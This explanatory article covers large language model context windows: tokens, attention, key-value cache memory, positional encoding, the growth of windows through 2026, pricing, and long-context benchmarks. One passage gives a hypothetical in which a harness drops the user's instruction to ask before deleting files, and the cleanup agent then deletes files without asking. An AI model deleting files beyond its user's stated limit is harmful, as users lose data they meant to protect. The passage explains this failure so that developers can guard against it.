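# Context window size in large language models, and whether it bears on planning and harm

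## What a context window is

A large language model is a program that takes in text and writes text that continues or answers it. Its context window is the maximum amount of text, input and output together, that it can take into account at one time. The text currently in the window is the model's context. Text outside the window can affect what the model writes next only through what the model learned in training. The leading models of 2026 have windows of about a million tokens. A token is a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word.

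A larger context window lets a model work from more material. It is less clear whether this also makes the model better at planning or more dangerous. Both questions depend on what material enters the window and what happens to it afterwards.

### Tokens, weights and attention

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes. It can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* gives an English average of about four characters per token, or 75 words per 100 tokens. The words "red" and "Red" can be different tokens, and so can "red" with a space in front of it. Two models may split the same sentence differently, and the ratio of tokens to words varies between languages, so a window of a given number of tokens has no exact length in words.

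The model converts each token into numbers and uses its weights to calculate with them. The weights are also numbers, billions of them in a large model, and they hold what the model learned. Training adjusts them over a very large body of text until the model predicts the next token well. After that, they stay fixed while people use the model. The prompt is the text that a person or program gives the model before it starts to write. Apart from some chance in the choice of words, an output depends on the weights, which are the same for every user, and on the context, which differs from one request to the next.

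Attention is the operation by which each token draws on information from other tokens in the window. For every token the model computes a query, a key and a value, each of them a list of numbers. It compares the query of the current token with the keys of the tokens up to that point, gives each of those tokens a share according to how well query and key match, and adds up their values in those proportions. In the sentence "Marta lent Jonas her bicycle and he brought it back", a large share at the word "it" might go to "bicycle". The model repeats this through many layers. A token outside the window has no key to match and no value to contribute, which is why the edge of the window is a hard one. (The number of comparisons also grows steeply with the length of the text, one of the reasons why windows have a limit at all.)

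### One token at a time

A model generates text one token at a time. It first processes the whole prompt and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software running the model picks one of these tokens and appends it to the context. The model then runs again on the longer context, and the process repeats until the model produces a marker for the end of the answer or reaches a limit. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka divides this process into two phases, "prefill" for processing the prompt and "decoding" for generating the answer. During decoding, the software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them at each step.

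A code sample in Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* shows a single step of the loop. The prompt is a multiple-choice question about the Latin for "ant". The developer has already written the start of the reply, "The answer is (", and set the output limit to one token. Claude Opus 4.5 takes 42 tokens of input, adds one token, the letter C, and stops. With a higher limit, the model would have run again on 43 tokens, the original 42 plus the C.

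Input and output therefore share one space. Every token that the model writes takes up room that the prompt could have used.

### What counts toward the window

A user who types a short question into a chat program sees only a small part of what the model receives. Anthropic's *Context windows* counts the model's output and everything in the request toward the window: the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever built the application), every message so far, documents and images, tool definitions, and tool results. In one of Anthropic's samples, a request with one picture and a six-word question came to 1,030 input tokens. In *Responses API*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported repeated errors for an overfull window, although the instructions were only 7,000 characters long (perhaps 1,750 tokens) and the users' messages were short. The developer suspected that an automatic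 file search was adding text, or that the service was adding old conversation by itself.

One model's published limits show how a context window is divided between input and output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, with at most 922,000 for input and at most 128,000 for output. By the rule of thumb for English, the window holds close to 790,000 words, of which the model can write at most 96,000 in one response. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has since announced a successor.

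Suppose a request to GPT-6 Astra contains 2,000 tokens of system instructions, 8,000 of tool definitions, 120,000 from a long report, 15,000 of earlier conversation and 40,000 of tool results. The input totals 185,000 tokens, which leaves 737,000 of the 922,000-token input allowance unused. The developer cannot use that remainder for a longer answer, because the output limit is 128,000 tokens however short the prompt is. An input of the full 922,000 tokens leaves exactly 128,000 tokens in the context window, enough for the longest output.

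Many current models work through a problem in reasoning tokens before the visible answer, and the user may never see this part of the output. Anthropic's guide repeats the question about the ant, using Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning switched on and an instruction to reply with the letter only. The visible reply is again C, but the output count is 32 tokens. Harder problems take far more. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the GPT-5.5 generation, gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, and advises developers who are starting out to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together. A model can use its whole allowance on reasoning, in which case the developer pays for the tokens but receives no visible text.

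Whether old reasoning keeps taking up space in later turns varies by model. Anthropic's service keeps it by default for Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models and removes it for earlier ones. OpenAI's guide describes reasoning tokens as discarded between turns, but its *Using GPT-6* lists an option to preserve them among the features of the newer model family.

### Three turns of a chat

A model keeps no record of an exchange after it answers. Its weights don't change, and the next request starts from whatever text that request contains. OpenAI's developer guide to conversation state describes each request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's service works the same way by default. A conversation seems continuous to the user because the chat program stores it and resends all of it with each new message.

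Anthropic's guide gives token counts for two such turns. The user greets Claude in 12 tokens, including the hidden ones that mark where a message begins and who wrote it, and the model answers "Hello!" in 6. The user then asks for a description of large language models. This second request contains the greeting, the reply and the new question, 30 tokens in all, and the model's answer takes 309. The third row of the table continues the chat with assumed counts of 15 tokens for a follow-up question and 200 for the answer.

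| Turn | Tokens sent to the model | Tokens the model writes | Tokens in the window at the end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| 2 | 30 | 309 | 339 |
| 3 (assumed) | 354 | 200 | 554 |

The user's three messages total about 39 tokens, but the program has sent 396 because it sent the first message three times and the second twice, along with the model's replies. Over a long conversation, the repeated text becomes much larger than the new text.

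Some services can store the conversation so the developer only has to send the latest message. OpenAI has this feature, and Anthropic is testing a version in which a stored thread expires five minutes after its last request. The earlier text still has to go into the context window, and OpenAI bills all of it as input with each request.

Developers can also edit the stored conversation. Anthropic tells them that the earlier replies in a request need not have come from Claude, and in its sample the developer types the "Hello!" from the first turn into the second request. The model has no other record to check these replies against. It can use information from last week's session only if a program saved that information elsewhere and puts it back into the context. This is called persistent memory.

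### Agents and harnesses

An agent is a model that runs in a loop, taking actions through tools and reading the results. It might search the web, open a file or run a command, then choose its next action based on the result. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes one such system, OpenAI's software-writing agent Codex.

The harness is the software around the model that runs the model's tools and controls what goes into its context. According to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, the model in Codex reasons at each step, while the harness executes the commands, collects their output, manages permissions and determines when the loop is done.

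Agents fill a context window much faster than people who chat. A user's single instruction can set off a long series of requests, each containing the results of all the earlier actions. According to OpenAI's article on Codex, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it replies to the user, enough to exhaust the window.

### What happens when the text no longer fits

The service may refuse a request that is too long for the window. By default, OpenAI's service returns an error when the input is too long, according to its *Module* page on truncation. Anthropic's service also rejects a prompt that is longer than the window. If the prompt fits but leaves too little room for the answer, Claude models from the 4.5 generation onwards begin to write and stop where the window ends, and the developer receives a code indicating the reason.

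The software can instead cut old text. OpenAI's other setting drops items from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits, and Anthropic mentions that chat programs can work "first in, first out". In Google's *Manage application history*, the developer's application has to select which parts of a long history to send. A third method, compaction, replaces earlier context with a shorter summary. The version in OpenAI's *Compact conversation* keeps all the user's messages and puts a single compressed item after them.

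A developer whose overlong request is refused at least learns of the problem, but may not notice if the text is cut instead. An older edition of Anthropic's page implies that Claude models before Sonnet 3.7 truncated overlong text silently, and that the company switched to error messages to make the behaviour more predictable. A developer on OpenAI's forum complained in *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior* that the automatic setting was trimming anything above about 75,000 tokens, far below the models' limits. This is one person's unconfirmed report, but if it is right, even developers who kept well within the published limit could have lost text.

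The text removed may include an instruction. Raschka gives the example of a model with a window of 8,192 tokens and an application that reserves 1,500 of them for the answer, which leaves 6,692 for input. An agent working within that budget might be asked to tidy up a computer's disk. The user's first message, 150 tokens long, describes the job and tells the agent to ask before deleting any file. Eventually the instructions, commands and results add up to 7,000 tokens, 308 too many. The harness removes the oldest items first, so it drops the user's message and a 200-token list of folders from the first command. The remaining 6,650 tokens fit and include a recent warning that the disk is almost full, but the instruction to ask before deleting files is gone.

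On its next step the model may well delete files without asking. It would still follow the instruction if it were in the context, but nothing there shows that a message is missing unless the harness leaves a note. A harness can guard against this failure by never dropping the first message, but that doesn't protect conditions users add halfway through a job. Compaction has a similar weakness, since a summary can leave out an important line. Raschka advises making the rule for cutting explicit and testing it. With a window of a million tokens, the harness in this example would not have needed to cut anything for a long time, though an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill that window too.

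## Why the window has a limit, and how it grew from GPT-3 to 2026

Three things limit the length of a context window: the computation attention requires, the memory needed to store intermediate results for every token, and the way the model tracks token order. Engineers have eased all three limits since 2020, but a fix for one often leaves the others in place, which is partly why windows took years to grow from two thousand tokens to a million.

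### Computation

In a model like GPT-3, attention compares each token with itself and with every token before it, so a text of n tokens takes n(n + 1)/2 comparisons. That is 10 for four tokens, 36 for eight, about 2.1 million for 2,048 and about 500 billion for a million. This growth is quadratic. Dotson (2026), in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents*, gives the usual shorthand that doubling the tokens quadruples the attention work. The model repeats these comparisons in every attention head of every layer. Heads are parallel copies of the attention operation, each with its own queries, keys and values, and GPT-3 has 96 of them in each of its 96 layers.

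Attention is a small part of the work when the text is short, because most of the calculation for each token doesn't depend on the text's length. GPT-3 represents each token by d = 12,288 numbers and has about 12d² weights in each layer. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition per token, or about 24d² operations per layer. Attention, which compares a token with n earlier ones and adds up their values, takes about 4nd operations. The two are equal when n = 6d, or roughly 74,000 tokens. For the last token of GPT-3's window, attention would come to less than 3 percent of the other work, even with full attention in every layer (GPT-3 used a partly local pattern in alternate layers, which takes less computation). For the millionth token, it would be more than 13 times the other work.

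Storing the attention scores was a more pressing problem in 2020. Ordinary software wrote the complete table of scores to the processor's main memory and read it back for the next step. For a million tokens, the table for a single head in a single layer has a trillion entries and takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per entry.

FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, never stores the full table. It loads a block of queries, keys and values into the small, fast memory on the chip, calculates their scores, and adds the weighted values to a running result. For each query it also keeps the highest score so far and a running total, so that it can rescale the earlier result when a later block contains a higher score. The number of comparisons is the same as with the full table, and so is the result, apart from rounding. The extra memory grows only in proportion to the text's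 length, and Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 up to three times faster at 1,024 tokens.

Sparse attention reduces that number by leaving most pairs out. The simplest version lets a token draw only on its nearest neighbours, say the last 4,096 tokens. This takes little compute, but information from further back can then reach the token only indirectly, through several layers. In September 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a version called DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which picks tokens by content. A small component called the lightning indexer scores every earlier token for relevance to the current one, and the model then runs its full attention over the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. In a text of 131,072 tokens, that is one in 64. DeepSeek cut the price of its service by more than half on the day of the release.

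The indexer still has to compare each token with all earlier ones, so the selection step grows quadratically. Each comparison takes less compute than a full one because the indexer uses few heads and low-precision numbers. If it takes a twentieth as much (an assumed figure), selection for the last token of a 131,072-token text takes as much compute as 6,554 full comparisons. Attention over the chosen tokens adds 2,048, and the total of 8,602 is about a fifteenth of the original work. At a million tokens, selection takes the equivalent of 50,000 full comparisons and attention still takes 2,048, so the saving is about nineteenfold. Under this assumption, it can never exceed twentyfold, however long the text. Selection can also miss important text, because if the indexer gives a low score to the one sentence that matters, the layer's attention will leave it out.

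Linear attention removes the quadratic growth altogether. Ordinary attention calculates a weight exp(q·k) for each pair of query q and key k, and this has to be done pair by pair. Linear attention replaces the weight with a product φ(q)·φ(k), where φ is some simple function applied to each list of numbers separately. Leaving aside the division that makes the shares add up to one, the output for a token is then

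φ(q₁)·φ(k₁)v₁ + φ(q₁)·φ(k₂)v₂ + … = φ(q₁)·[φ(k₁)v₁ + φ(k₂)v₂ + …]

The sum in square brackets doesn't contain the query, so the software can keep it as a table of fixed size and add one term for each new token. The thousandth token and the millionth therefore take the same amount of computation. With 128 numbers per key and per value, the table has 128 × 128 = 16,384 entries, as many numbers as ordinary attention stores for the keys and values of 64 tokens.

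A million tokens cannot be compressed into the space of 64 without loss, and models that rely on linear attention alone tend to be weak at retrieving an exact detail. Developers therefore build hybrids, in which some layers keep full attention. In MiniMax-01, which the Chinese company MiniMax released in January 2025 and trained on texts of up to a million tokens, seven of every eight layers are linear. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, from October 2025, has three linear layers for each full one. The computation in a hybrid's full layers still grows with the square of the text's length, but there are fewer of these layers.

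### Memory

The stored keys and values of all the tokens in the window make up the key-value cache. Its size follows from the design of the model:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value, and the head dimension is the length of each. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with 96 heads of dimension 128, which gives 12,288 numbers per layer. At two bytes per number, the cache takes 2 × 96 × 12,288 × 2 = 4,718,592 bytes, or about 4.7 megabytes, per token. A later design with 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of dimension 128 takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes.

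| Design | Cache per token | At 2,048 tokens | At 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3 (96 layers, 96 key-value heads) | 4.7 MB | 9.7 GB | 4.7 TB |
| 80 layers, 8 key-value heads | 0.33 MB | 0.67 GB | 328 GB |

GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes. The cache for a single million-token conversation would have been more than thirteen times that size.

The 80-layer design is Meta's Llama 3 70B. It saves memory mostly through grouped-query attention, which Joshua Ainslie and colleagues at Google described in 2023. The model has 64 query heads, and each group of eight shares one set of keys and values, so the cache is an eighth of the size it would be if every head had its own set. DeepSeek went further and stores a compressed version from which the model can recover each head's keys and values. Its V3 model keeps 576 numbers per token in each of 61 layers, about 70 kilobytes in all,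 so a million tokens take about 70 gigabytes. DeepSeek's sparse attention doesn't shrink the cache, because the software has to keep every earlier token in case it is among the 2,048 selected for a later one.

All users share one copy of the weights, but each conversation needs its own cache. A server with eight Nvidia H100 processors has 640 gigabytes of memory. The weights of Llama 3 70B take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which leaves 500. If nothing else took up space, the server could hold about 190 conversations of 8,000 tokens, or a single one of a million tokens. The processors also have to read the cache for each new token they generate, so a long context slows down the answer.

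The formula agrees reasonably well with the amount of memory developers say their models need. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *20 posts tagged “long-context”*, lists the requirements of two models that Alibaba's Qwen team released in January 2025, both able to take a million tokens. At full length, the smaller one, with 7 billion weights, needs at least 120 gigabytes of processor memory, and the one with 14 billion needs at least 320. Applied to the published designs (28 layers with 4 key-value heads, and 48 layers with 8), the formula gives caches of 57 and 197 gigabytes. Weights and intermediate results take up much of the rest.

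Willison ran the smaller model on his own computer and asked it to describe 63,014 tokens of program code, as counted by OpenAI's tokenizer. The answer covered little more than the last file, because Ollama, the program he used to run the model, had a default limit of 2,048 tokens, the same as GPT-3's window, and had passed on only that much. When he raised the limit to 80,000, his computer ran out of memory. It had 64 gigabytes, some of it already in use. Another developer ran a compressed version of the model on a fast Apple desktop, where it took 350 seconds to process a prompt of 120,000 tokens.

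### Position

Attention adds up values, and a sum comes out the same in any order. Without some extra signal, a token would draw on "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" in the same way. GPT-2 and GPT-3 get this signal from a table learned in training, which holds one list of numbers for each position. The model adds that list to the token at that position. GPT-3's table has 2,048 entries, so the model has nothing to add to token 2,049. This limit is built into the model, and more memory would not raise it.

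Most later models use rotary encoding, which Jianlin Su and colleagues introduced in 2021. It divides each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle that depends on the position of the token. At position m, the pair (x, y) becomes

(x cos mθ − y sin mθ, x sin mθ + y cos mθ)

Each pair rotates at its own speed, which is θᵢ = 10,000^(−2(i−1)/d) for pair number i in a head of dimension d. When attention compares a query at position m with a key at position n, the two rotations partly cancel, so position affects the result only through the difference m − n. Two words three tokens apart therefore have the same positional relation at the start of a text as in the middle.

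With rotary embeddings, the software can calculate an angle for any position, so no table limits the length. Models still break down soon after they pass their training length. In an attention head of dimension 128, the dimensions form 64 pairs that rotate at different speeds. The fastest pair makes a full turn about every six tokens, and the slowest about every 54,000. Training on texts of 4,096 tokens covers every angle of the fast pairs many times but turns the slowest by only about 27 degrees. Beyond 4,096 tokens, the slow pairs reach angles that never occurred in training.

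In 2023 Shouyuan Chen and colleagues at Meta proposed position interpolation, which instead compresses the positions by multiplying each one by the old window length divided by the new one. To stretch a window from 2,048 tokens to 32,768, it divides each position by 16, so token 32,000 gets the angles that belonged to token 2,000. All angles stay within the range used in the original training, and the Llama models needed only about a thousand more training steps to adapt. But neighbouring tokens are now only a sixteenth of a position apart, so the fast pairs distinguish one word from the next less clearly.

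YaRN, a method by Bowen Peng and colleagues from the same year, adjusts each pair according to its speed. For a model trained at 4,096 tokens, it leaves alone every pair that makes more than 32 full turns within that length. It applies the full squeeze to pairs that complete less than one turn, and a partial squeeze to the rest. With 64 pairs, 21 stay as they were, 18 change fully and 25 change in part. YaRN also multiplies the attention scores by a constant, which keeps the shares from spreading too thinly over a longer text. Peng and colleagues used it to extend Llama 2 from 4,096 to about 128,000 tokens, with roughly a tenth of the training text that earlier methods had needed.

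These adjustments work best together with training on long texts, which is expensive for the reasons given under computation, so developers leave it until late in training. Meta trained Llama 3 mostly on texts of 8,000 tokens, then lengthened them to 128,000 in six stages that used about 800 billion tokens, or about 5 percent of the total. Long texts are also scarce. According to Willison's notes on Google's announcement of Gemini 1.5, a million tokens is about seven novels, and few single documents are that long.

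Some models therefore have a published window much longer than the texts they were trained on. The Qwen models with a million-token window were trained on texts of up to 262,144 tokens. For longer inputs, they depend on a technique called Dual Chunk Attention, which reuses position numbers from the trained range for distant tokens. Willison reports the Qwen team's warning that accuracy may fall beyond 262,144 tokens in software without the team's modifications.

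### The record from 2019 to 2026

All eight sizes of GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens, according to OpenAI's May 2020 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. People often say wrongly that GPT-3 started with 4,096. The mistake probably comes from later members of the family, such as text-davinci-003 of November 2022, which took about 4,000 tokens and which OpenAI also listed as GPT-3 for a time. The original Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 for writing code, had reached 4,096 in 2021.

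The table gives the month in which the developer announced the model or the window.

| Date | Model | Window in tokens |
|---|---|---:|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 1,024 |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 2,048 |
| August 2021 | Codex | 4,096 (later about 8,000) |
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4,096 (16,384 from June) |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 8,192 and 32,768 |
| May 2023 | Claude | 100,000 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 128,000 |
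| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 | 200,000 |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,000,000 (preview; later 2,000,000) |
| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-1M | 1,000,000 |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 10,000,000 (claimed) |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | about 1,050,000 |
| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,000,000 (beta) |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,000,000 (beta until March) |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | about 1,000,000 |
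| May 2026 | SubQ | 12,000,000 (claimed) |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 |
| October 2026 | Fern 0.1 | 10,000,000 (claimed) |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 1,050,000 |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1,000,000 |
| December 2026 | Savant | 4,000,000 (claimed) |

The largest window on offer grew about a thousandfold in the five years from GPT-2 to Gemini 1.5 Pro, doubling every six months. The newest models from the three best-known laboratories have windows of about a million tokens, whereas growth at that pace would have produced some 50 million by the end of 2026. Kavukcuoglu's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) announced Google's latest model on 18 November, and NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window* reports from the model card that the million covers input and output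 together. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives a million for all four current Claude models, including Fable 5.2, announced on 9 November according to EconoTimes' *NEAR AI Catalog Entry Gives Claude Fable 5.2 a One-Million-Token Context Window* (2026). The figure for the GPT-6.2 models, 1,050,000, comes from a software directory, TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Sol* (2026), and matches the one OpenAI publishes for GPT-6 Astra.

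Window sizes have not held perfectly steady. Price Per Token's price comparison *Google API Pricing (Updated 2025)* (2025) lists Gemini 1.5 Pro with 2 million tokens. This fits a November 2024 remark in Willison's notes by Steven Johnson, who worked on Google's NotebookLM. He recalled a window of about 1,500 words in the summer of 2022 and put the current one at up to 1.5 million words, which is 2 million tokens by the usual rule of thumb. Google's next flagship model had a smaller window, which Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* gives as 1,048,576 tokens. OpenAI reached a million with GPT-4.1, then sold GPT-5.2 with 400,000. Shortly before GPT-5.4 was released, The Decoder's *GPT-5.4 reportedly brings a million-token context window and an extreme reasoning mode* relayed that the model would return to a million. Anthropic's Opus line stayed at 200,000 until version 4.6, according to The Decoder's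 *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*.

The plateau doesn't seem to be a technical limit, since the laboratories could evidently build longer windows than they chose to sell. Willison noted in February 2024 that Google had already tried Gemini 1.5 with 10 million tokens in research. A month later, Anthropic announced that all three Claude 3 models could accept more than a million tokens, but offered 200,000. One motive may be memory use, since a single very long conversation can occupy a server that would otherwise serve many people. Another may be weak demand, as Alex Whedon, the chief executive of Subquadratic, told Dotson that the companies his firm has worked with typically keep to between 100,000 and 200,000 tokens even when the model would take a million.

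Long context windows became more widely available after 2024. In 2025 Anthropic offered a million-token window only to customers who had bought at least $400 of credit. As of late 2026, even Claude Haiku 5.5, its cheapest current model, has one, up from 200,000 tokens in Haiku 4.5. Output limits rose severalfold over the same period. Gemini 1.5 Pro could write at most 8,192 tokens in one response, while Gemini 4 Neon can write 64,000, or up to a million in a slower background mode. Claude Opus 4 could write up to 32,000, and the current Claude models can write up to 128,000.

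The same number of tokens can also hold less text than before. With Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The published window stayed the same, but a million tokens now hold roughly 555,000 English words, about a quarter fewer than the 750,000 or so they held in earlier Claude models.

### Claims of ten million and more

Meta's figure of 10 million tokens for Llama 4 Scout was the largest any major developer had published when the model came out. Meta trained Scout on texts of up to 256,000 tokens, so the figure is only right if the model still works at about forty times that length. On the day of the release, Willison called the 10 million "claimed".

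Two smaller companies followed in 2026. Subquadratic started in May with $29 million in seed funding and a model called SubQ, which it said had a window of 12 million tokens. Mirendil reported 10 million for its Fern 0.1 in October. Subquadratic put its next model, Savant, on general sale on 2 December with a window of 4 million, a third of the size it had announced in May. Whedon told Dotson that he wanted customers to get used to windows of this size first, and that the company would collect feedback before going to 12 million.

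According to Dotson, Subquadratic uses sparse attention, so the model calculates only the relations between tokens that matter. This addresses the amount of calculation, but storage is a separate problem. The 80-layer design from the memory table would need a 3.9-terabyte cache for 12 million tokens, so a window of that size requires either a much smaller cache per token or a lot of hardware. All these window sizes are the companies' own figures for how much text their systems will accept. Only tests can show whether a model can find and combine information across that much text.

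### What long prompts cost

Developers pay for each token of input and output, so a long prompt costs more than a short one even at a constant rate. Several companies have also charged a higher rate once the prompt passes a certain length. GPT-4 had an early form of this pricing in March 2023, when its 32,768-token version cost $60 per million input tokens, twice the price of the 8,192-token version. A prompt that filled the larger window cost almost two dollars.

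Google charges more per token for some models once a prompt passes a set length. In May 2024, Willison noted that Gemini 1.5 Pro cost $3.50 per million input tokens up to 128,000 tokens and $7 beyond that. In the price list from the time of Gemini 3.1, Google charges $2 for input and $12 for output up to 200,000 tokens, and $4 and $18 above that, while its smaller Flash models have one price at every length. Anthropic adopted the practice in August 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4 received its million-token window. Above 200,000 tokens, the input price doubled from $3 to $6 and the output price rose by half, from $15 to $22.50. Opus 4.6 started with the same mark-up.

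Anthropic then dropped the higher rate for long requests. In *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, which Willison dates to 13 March 2026, Anthropic promised to charge the same rate per token for a request of 900,000 tokens as for one of 9,000. At Opus 4.6's rate of $5 per million input tokens, the longer request's input cost $4.50, down from $9 under the old rule.

Google appears to have done the same with its Gemini 4 models, although the evidence comes from third parties. Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026), a guide from a company that sells access to models, gives one price for Gemini 4 Argon at any prompt length. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) found no price threshold for Neon, whose input costs $3 per million tokens. At that rate, a prompt of 900,000 tokens costs $2.70, not much more than a prompt of 32,768 tokens cost with GPT-4 in 2023.

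OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. It introduced GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a surcharge for long prompts, but by March 2026 GPT-5.4 had one above 272,000 tokens. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If the input exceeds 272,000 tokens, the input rate doubles and the output rate rises by half for the entire request, so a prompt of 272,000 tokens costs $2.72 and one of 273,000 costs $5.46. GPT-6.2 Astra is cheaper, at $8 and $40, but Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives these as the prices below 272,000 tokens. TrustList lists the same surcharge for GPT-6.2 Sol.

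These prices don't directly show what a long prompt costs the company. The computation attention requires rises gradually with prompt length, whereas the surcharge is added in a single step, and a company can absorb the cost of long prompts to win customers. Anthropic's removal of the surcharge is therefore weak evidence about its technology. The prices do affect how people build agents, because an agent resends its context with every call.

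Much of that repeated expense is avoidable. If the beginning of a prompt is the same as in the previous request, the service can reuse the stored keys and values and skip most of the calculation. If an agent makes 100 calls to GPT-6 Astra with the same 300,000 tokens of context, the input costs $6 per call without reuse, or $600 in total. With reuse, the first call costs $7.50, because OpenAI charges extra for storing the cache, and each later call costs 60 cents, for a total of about $67. These figures leave out the few new tokens in each call. Google's list price for Gemini 3.1 Pro adds a storage charge of $4.50 per million tokens per hour, since the cache takes up memory for as long as the service keeps it.

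## How well models use a long context

A model's effective context length is the longest input on which it still performs a given task well. It is often much shorter than the context window, and it varies with the task and the standard of performance required.

A model's effective length can differ widely between tasks. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), on inputs from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Suppose effective length is the longest input on which the model scores at least 85 percent. When the task was to look up facts planted in the text, the model scored 100 percent at 8,000 tokens and 99 percent at 128,000, so its effective length was at least 128,000. When it had to tell four similar items apart, its score fell from 91 percent at 8,000 tokens to 74 percent at 16,000, so its effective length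 for that task was less than 16,000.

The window is an upper limit on all these lengths, and a buyer can learn little else from it. In *Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability*, nrehiew gives the extreme case of a model that accepts a million tokens but was trained on sequences of 4,000. Such a model probably can't use most of its window for anything.

### What the tests ask a model to do

The oldest kind of test hides one sentence, the "needle", in a long text about other things and checks whether the model can find it. In an example from Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), the long text is a collection of essays by the programmer Paul Graham, and the needle is a remark that a college classmate's best writing tip was to write every week. The question is "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" It shares most of its words with the needle, so matching words is nearly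 enough to find the answer. Chroma sells retrieval software, which picks out short relevant passages so that developers needn't send the model everything. The company therefore has an interest in showing that long prompts work badly, but it published its code and kept the question fixed while varying the amount of surrounding text.

Google researchers devised a harder test, multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR), in 2024, and OpenAI released its own version in 2025. For example, a user might ask for a poem about snow eight times during a long conversation, in between requests for poems about rain and essays about snow. The last message tells the model to repeat the third snow poem word for word. Matching words turns up eight candidates, so the model also has to work out which came third.

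In state tracking, unlike in these two tests, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the model has to calculate it. Yen and colleagues use the game with cups and balls. If a ball starts under cup 1 and someone swaps cups 1 and 3, then cups 3 and 4, the ball ends up under cup 4, although no line of the text contains that fact. Their version has 100 tables with five cups and three balls each, and the question is about one table. A person with pen and paper could follow any number of swaps, because the list of positions never gets longer.

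Long inputs are hard because one missed swap can spoil the result. If we assume each swap takes 12 tokens, a prompt of 8,000 tokens contains about 7 swaps for the table in question, and a prompt of 128,000 tokens contains about 107. A model that handles each swap correctly 98 percent of the time would handle all 7 correctly in 87 percent of cases and all 107 in 12 percent.

Pattern learning, by contrast, should improve with a longer history if the model uses all of the evidence in it. In another task from the same benchmark, two simulated players with hidden habits play rock-paper-scissors, and the model has to give the probabilities of their next moves. If one player repeats a winning move 70 percent of the time, an estimate of that rate from ten observed wins will typically be off by about 14 percentage points, and one from a thousand wins by about 1.4.

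Many practical questions require combining facts from different parts of the context. Chroma tested this with chat histories averaging 113,000 tokens. In one, the user mentions going to a gardening workshop and, elsewhere, planting tomato saplings, and the question is how many days passed between the two. The answer is six, but Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly replied that the history didn't give the dates. All the model families Chroma tested did much better when given only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Reasoning before answering helped at both lengths, but the models still did better on the short version.

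### What happens as the input grows

RULER, which Cheng-Ping Hsieh and colleagues at Nvidia published in 2024, was the first widely used attempt to measure effective length. Its 13 tasks include finding several pieces of hidden information at once, following a chain of variables (X is 7, Y equals X, Z equals Y) and picking out the most frequent words. Hsieh and colleagues set the passing score at 85.6 percent, which an older model, Llama 2 7B, scored at 4,000 tokens. A model's effective length is the longest input at which it still passes. All 17 models tested had advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half passed at that length. GPT-4 had a window of 128,000 tokens and an effective length of 64,000.

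Models have become much better at simple lookup since then. Yen and colleagues found that five commercial models from mid-2026 were close to perfect on it at 512,000 tokens. Their own benchmark, a joint project of Princeton University and the trading firm Jane Street, consists of six state-tracking and six pattern-learning tasks, with no simple lookup. Besides the games, the tasks include following changes to real program code, predicting a chess player's next move and forecasting world events.

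The table gives results for the five commercial models. Each number is how many standard deviations a score lies above the average for all 30 models and all lengths.

| Model | State tracking, 8,000 tokens | 64,000 | 128,000 | Pattern learning, 8,000 tokens | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 1.34 | 1.28 | 1.59 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.97 | 1.18 | 1.09 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
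| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 1.30 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.92 | 1.45 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.51 | 1.60 | 1.17 |

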